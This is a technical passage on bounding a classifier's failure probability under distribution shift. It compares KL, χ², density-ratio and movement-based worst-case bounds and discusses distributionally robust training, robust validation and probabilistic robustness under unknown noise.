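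When failures are rare, it is easy to construct a shift that greatly raises the failure probability but barely changes the distribution of leads. Suppose one input in 1,000 is now a snow-covered traffic light that the classifier gets wrong. The failure probability rises from 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, but the cumulative distribution of leads changes by at most 0.001 at any point. A monitor that tracks leads would need about two million inputs to distinguish that change from chance. If the wrong answers have the same distribution of leads as the right ones, the monitor can't detect the shift from any number of inputs.

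In driving, Li, Cao and colleagues consider near-miss measures such as time to collision reliable for ranking how severe situations are but unreliable for measuring absolute risk, because many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely. Similarly, a sharp rise in small margins is a good reason to investigate a classifier but a poor basis for computing its new failure probability.

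Labels can show how often the classifier fails on deployment inputs, but this is slow when failures are rare. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that an earlier sequential test for harmful shifts needs the true label for each prediction, immediately or after a delay. After the toy classifier's shift to −1, a tester would have to label about 32,000 inputs on average to find the first failure.

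Detecting a change in the correct answers, as when a city legalises turning right on red, also requires labels if the classifier's own data is the only evidence. A small random sample of labelled images is enough, because the new mistakes are common. If the rule affects 2% of images, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected image.

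## How bad can a shift of a given size be?

Monitoring reveals a shift only after it has begun. Before deployment, a tester who can't predict how inputs will differ from P0 may still be able to put an upper bound on how much they will differ. The tester can then find the highest failure probability among all distributions within that bound, which no shift within the bound can exceed.

The bound's usefulness depends on how we measure the size of a shift. For a single shift of the toy classifier, whose margin is 5 + X, the bounds below range from 4.5% to the exact failure probability, 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

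### Shifts that change how often inputs arrive

Let p be the failure probability under P0 and q the failure probability after the shift. Suppose the shift only changes the frequencies of inputs that P0 can already produce. The closest shifted distribution to P0 with failure probability q multiplies P0's density by q/p on every failing input and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) on every safe input. Varying the factor within either group only adds to the distance. We can therefore find the worst case by raising q until this distribution reaches the maximum allowed distance from P0. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) prove this for a broad family of distance measures in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*.

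If the limit is a KL divergence of ρ (rho) nats, the largest failure probability is the solution above p of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ.

Moving the mean of X from 0 to −1 is a shift of 0.5 nats. With p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ and ρ = 0.5, the solution is q = 4.5%. The two terms of the equation are then 0.544 and −0.044. The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015), a paper about finding groups in networks, proves that q is at most the larger of 2ρ/(1 + ln(1/p)) and e√(2p). Here that bound is 6.2%.

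If the limit is instead a χ² divergence, the average under P0 of (r − 1)² for a density ratio r, failing inputs in the two-factor distribution contribute (q − p)²/p and safe inputs contribute (q − p)²/(1 − p). The sum is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and setting it equal to ρ gives

q = p + √(ρp(1 − p)).

The shift to −1 has a χ² divergence of e − 1, or 1.72, so the bound is 7.0 × 10⁻⁴. Some papers define the χ² divergence with an extra factor of one half, which turns ρ into 2ρ in this formula.

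The third limit is a cap on the density ratio. If the shift makes no input more than c times as likely, the failing inputs together become at most c times as likely, so q is at most cp. For instance, when the share of night images rises from 50% to 90%, the largest ratio is 1.8, and the failure probability can't rise by more than 80%. The shift to −1 has no cap, because its ratio e^(−x − 1/2) grows without limit as x falls. If X could never fall below −8, the cap would be about 1,800 and q would be at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁴.

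These three bounds don't cover inputs that are impossible under P0. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that the KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution can produce such inputs, so no finite limit on the divergence allows them.

### Shifts that move inputs

A new camera may make every image slightly darker than the images in the test set. The most natural description of this shift is that each input has moved a short distance, possibly outside the support of P0.

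Suppose every input moves by at most ε (epsilon) and keeps its correct class, and the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance. An input that started with margin f(x) then ends with a margin of at least f(x) − Lε. It can fall below γ only if it started below γ + Lε, so

failure probability after the shift ≤ P0(f(X) < γ + Lε).

In the toy case, L is 1. Moving the mean of X to −1 moves every input by 1, so the bound at γ = 0 is P0(f(X) < 1), or 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The bound equals the exact failure probability after the shift, because every input moves straight towards the failure region.

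The probability that the margin falls below a positive threshold therefore bounds the error rate after a small enough shift. For example, if margins fall below 1 with probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, errors will be no more common than that after any shift that moves inputs by at most 1. Measuring this probability also takes about a hundredth as many ordinary samples as measuring the failure probability at γ = 0.

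The protection depends on both the slope and the margin. Classifier B, with margin 6 + 1.5X, has L = 1.5, so the same shift gives a bound of P0(f(X) < 1.5), or 1.35 × 10⁻³. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles both its margins and L, so the bound at γ = 0 doesn't change. This avoids the problem that raw margins have no fixed scale.

L is hard to find. If a tester could show only that L is at most 3 for the toy classifier, the bound would rise to P0(f(X) < 3), or 2.3%. The bound also holds only if no input moves further than ε. If one input in 1,000 may move further, the bound rises by 0.001, more than 30 times its original value.

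A limit on how far inputs move on average is much weaker than a limit on how far each input moves, because the worst shift can use all the movement on the inputs closest to failure. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into another. Birghila and colleagues show that the worst tail probability within a given Wasserstein distance is again the P0 probability of falling below a raised threshold. In the toy case, an average movement of 1 can move every input below −0.63 to just past −5, so 27% of inputs fail. An average movement of only 0.001 allows a failure probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 2,300 times the original.

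### Comparing the bounds on one shift

The table shows each limit for the toy classifier when the mean of X moves to −1. The true failure probability after the shift is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

| Measure of size | Size of this shift | Largest failure probability at that size | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.5 nats | 4.5% | 1,400 times too high |
| χ² divergence | 1.72 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 22 times too high |
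| Largest density ratio | unlimited | no bound | |
| Largest movement of any input | 1 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | exact |

The KL bound is tight, because the classifier fails 4.5% of the time on some distribution 0.5 nats from P0. That distribution takes 4.5% of its inputs from the failures and the rest from the safe inputs, keeping the proportions within each group the same as in P0. The shift to −1 is a very different distribution, and a formula in the survey implies that no other distribution within 0.5 nats of P0 has a lower average margin.

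For rare failures, the ratio of the KL bound to the χ² bound grows as p shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) shows that the KL bound behaves like ρ/ln(1/p) when p is very small, whereas the χ² bound shrinks like √p. Suppose the toy classifier failed 1,000 times less often, with p = 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the same size of shift, the χ² bound would fall from 0.070% to 0.0022%, but the KL bound would only fall from 4.5% to 2.9%.

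This makes a large KL set useless for certifying rare failures. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million after any shift with a χ² divergence of 1.72 requires a failure probability of at most about 6 × 10⁻¹³ under P0. For any shift with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, the same guarantee requires at most about 10^(−217,000).

More information about the density ratio makes the bound much tighter. For any number k above 1, q is at most

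(average under P0 of rᵏ)^(1/k) × p^(1 − 1/k).

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) chooses the k that gives the lowest bound. When the mean shifts to −1, the best k is about 5.5 and the bound is 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 1.3 times the true value. The same approach gives a lower bound of 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ that results when the mean shifts to 1 instead. But the tester has to know the averages of high powers of r. These averages depend on the inputs whose frequency rises most, and those inputs are often too rare in the data to measure.

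### The smallest harmful shift

We can also fix an unacceptable failure probability and ask how small a shift could cause it, which avoids choosing a limit on the shift's size in advance. Putting q = 0.001 into the KL equation for the toy classifier gives 0.0072 nats, so a shift of that size can raise the failure probability from 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ to one in 1,000.

A shift of 0.0072 nats is tiny compared with ordinary changes. Going from 50% to 90% night images is a shift of 0.37 nats, about 50 times larger. Making the classifier safer helps little, because for small q the smallest harmful shift is about q × (ln(q/p) − 1), which grows only logarithmically as p falls. A classifier that fails 1,000 times less often could still reach one failure in 1,000 after a shift of 0.014 nats, only twice as large as before.

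Most shifts of 0.0072 nats do far less harm. Moving the mean of X from 0 to −0.12 is a shift of that size, and it less than doubles the failure probability. To produce one failure in 1,000, the mean has to move by 1.9, and that is a shift of 1.8 nats, 255 times as large. A 0.0072-nat shift can produce that failure rate only by making the failing inputs, and no others, about 3,500 times as common.

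How likely a shift is to make the failing inputs more common depends on what those inputs share. If the classifier's mistakes are scattered, there is no reason to expect a brighter camera or a busier road to favor them. But if the failures all occur in one condition, such as snow, a cold winter could make them far more common. An attacker can also choose failing inputs deliberately. The 0.0072 figure shows that a small KL divergence can't rule out harm, and deciding whether harm is plausible requires looking at the failures.

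The results are less alarming under the other measures, where reaching one failure in 1,000 takes a χ² divergence of 3.5, a density ratio of 3,500 or a movement of 1.9. The density ratio and the movement are also easier to judge, because an engineer may know how much darker a new camera's images can be but has no intuition about nats.

### Robustness to shift is performance in the tail

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply the same worst case to average losses of any kind, and prove that it depends only on the tail of the losses under P0. For a χ² limit of ρ, the largest average loss is the minimum over all numbers η (eta) of

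η + √(1 + ρ) × √(average under P0 of max(loss − η, 0)²).

Losses below the best cut-off η contribute nothing, and those above it contribute the square of their excess over η. A developer can therefore prepare for unknown shifts by reducing the largest losses on the available data. The tail matters even when no single failure is a disaster, because hard inputs may become common later.

A distribution's density ratio to P0 never exceeds c exactly when the distribution describes a subpopulation that makes up at least 1/c of P0. The largest average loss under this cap is therefore the average loss of the worst such subpopulation, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 1/c.

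Duchi and Namkoong trained models to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the average loss. In one experiment, they replaced between 0% and 10% of a set of handwritten digits with typed ones and tested the classifiers on typed digits. The worst-case training used a χ² limit of 100 in the convention used here.

| Typed digits in training | Error on typed digits, ordinary training | Error on typed digits, robust training |
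|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

On handwritten digits, the robust models lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A limit of 100 allows a shift to all typed digits if they make up at least 1% of the training data. At 0.1%, that shift exceeds the limit, yet the error still fell. But with no typed digits in training, the robust model did worse on typed sixes, with an error of 38.4% compared with 35.6% for the ordinary model.

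They found a similar trade-off when predicting crime rates for communities. The robust models had similar or slightly higher median errors than the ordinary ones and much smaller maximum errors. In a third test, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% to 17%, counting an answer as right if the true breed was among the model's five best guesses. Overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%. Duchi and Namkoong suspect this happened because the robust objective also reduced overfitting, so the experiment is weak evidence for their explanation.

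These are all common failures. If a one-in-a-million failure never occurs in training, the method has no large loss to reduce, so the theory applies to rare failures more directly than the method does.

### How large should the set be?

Duchi and Namkoong leave open how best to choose the distance and size. They suggest splitting the training data into dissimilar groups, for instance by the value being predicted, and choosing the size that gives the best result on the worst group. If a small data set from an unusually difficult group is available, the developer can use it to choose the size instead. In Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, tuning on such a data set also helped on groups much rarer than the one it came from.

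Cauchois and colleagues use the worst case to test a finished model instead of training a new one. Their method, robust validation, applies to prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the correct one with a stated probability, such as 95%. Each label gets a score, and the list contains every label that scores at or below a cut-off. By the two-factor argument, the cut-off needed after the worst shift is still a percentile of the original scores, but a higher one. With a χ² limit of 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires roughly the 97th percentile instead of the 95th.

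One method bases the shift size on variation within the validation data, because future data may differ from today's average as much as parts of today's data do. It draws random directions in the input space and, along each one, finds the slice where the lists of predicted labels most often miss the correct label, ignoring slices that contain too little of the data. It then chooses a cut-off that works in the worst slice for most directions and converts that cut-off into a shift size.

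On the new CIFAR-10 test set, ordinary lists built for 95% coverage contained the right label only 88% of the time. On the new ImageNet test set, coverage was 80% instead of the intended 90%. The robust lists had higher coverage on both and weren't much longer. In the earlier experiment with nine data sets and artificial tilts, a fixed limit of 0.01 raised average coverage above 95% on five data sets where ordinary lists fell short.

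This way of choosing the size is of little use for studying one-in-a-million failures. If every slice holds at least a third of the data, no slice can have more than three times the overall failure rate. To find out whether failures cluster in a rarer condition, the tester needs a collection of failures, which importance sampling or splitting can provide.

Birghila and colleagues choose the size of the shift by measuring the distance between a fitted model and the data behind it. Their example uses 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, with a generalised Pareto tail fitted to the largest 5%. The worst-case tails within the chosen distances lay only slightly above the 95% confidence interval of the fitted tail, which they take as a sign that the model suits the data. The agreement is partly built in, because for one of the two distances they chose a setting that makes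 the worst-case tail as heavy as the upper end of a confidence interval allows. The data also come from a single period, so the distance reflects errors in fitting past claims, not later changes in how buildings burn.

Even when the tester expects no shift, the set can't be arbitrarily small, because P0 is estimated from data. Fitting ten parameters to a million records typically leaves an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. With that limit, the KL bound on the toy classifier's failure probability is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 11 times the estimate. This is a reasonable allowance for error in P0 if the model has the right form. KL may be a poor choice of distance when tails are heavy because, according to *What's in a ball?* (2015), even the smallest KL set around a heavy-tailed model includes implausible distributions with infinite averages.

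A tester who knows the groups that make up P0 can often avoid choosing a size. If the shift only changes how common the groups are, the overall failure probability can't exceed that of the worst group. In the earlier example, half the images and 90 of the 100 stored failures were night images, so the failure probability at night is 1.8 times the average. Changing the share of night images can't raise the overall failure probability above that, however large the shift is in nats.

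### When the noise distribution is unknown

The same problem affects probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction survives random noise, because its value depends on the noise distribution the tester assumes. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumed distribution with a set of allowed ones, all limited to changes of a given size, and reports the lowest probability of a correct answer over the set.

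The result lies between ordinary probabilistic robustness and robustness to attack. For example, suppose noise changes the toy classifier's input by at most 1.5 from X = −4, where the margin is 1. Uniform noise causes a failure one time in six. If the set contains every distribution within the limit, the worst one always subtracts 1.5 and so always causes a failure, as an attacker would. The measure is therefore informative only if the set excludes some distributions.

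Wang and colleagues restrict the noise to mixtures of a few normal distributions. They generate a small noise pattern, enlarge it to the size of the image and squeeze its values to stay within the limit. A small neural network, trained to lower the classifier's margin, sets the parameters of the mixture. The tester then draws noise from the trained mixture and counts the errors on test images that the classifier originally got right.

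The experiments covered four network designs and three datasets of small photographs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 0.063 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, predictions stayed correct 97.2% of the time under uniform noise and 76.3% under the learned noise, a failure rate 8.5 times as high. Under a strong standard attack, no prediction stayed correct. In all 12 combinations of network and dataset, the result under the learned noise fell between those under the fixed noise distributions and those under the attacks.

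The learned noise may be far from the worst in the set, because the training can miss it. Wang and colleagues compared generators that take different information into account:

| The noise may depend on | Predictions that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.3% |
| The label | 64.9% |
| The image | 84.2% |
| The image and the label | 76.3% |

A generator that takes the image as input can produce any noise that a generator without it can, so the true minimum can't be higher when the noise may depend on the image. Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind, yet their estimate rose by 11 points when they allowed this dependence, which suggests the search was incomplete. The rise also doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate. The estimate for the same classifier also rose from 76% to 86% when a different network supplied the image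 features, another sign of incomplete search.

The divergence formulas and the margin bound give upper limits on the failure probability. A search like this one gives only a lower limit on the worst case, because it may miss worse noise. Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, which is true compared with an arbitrary choice of noise. A safety case would need to show that no allowed noise gives a higher failure probability, which is harder.
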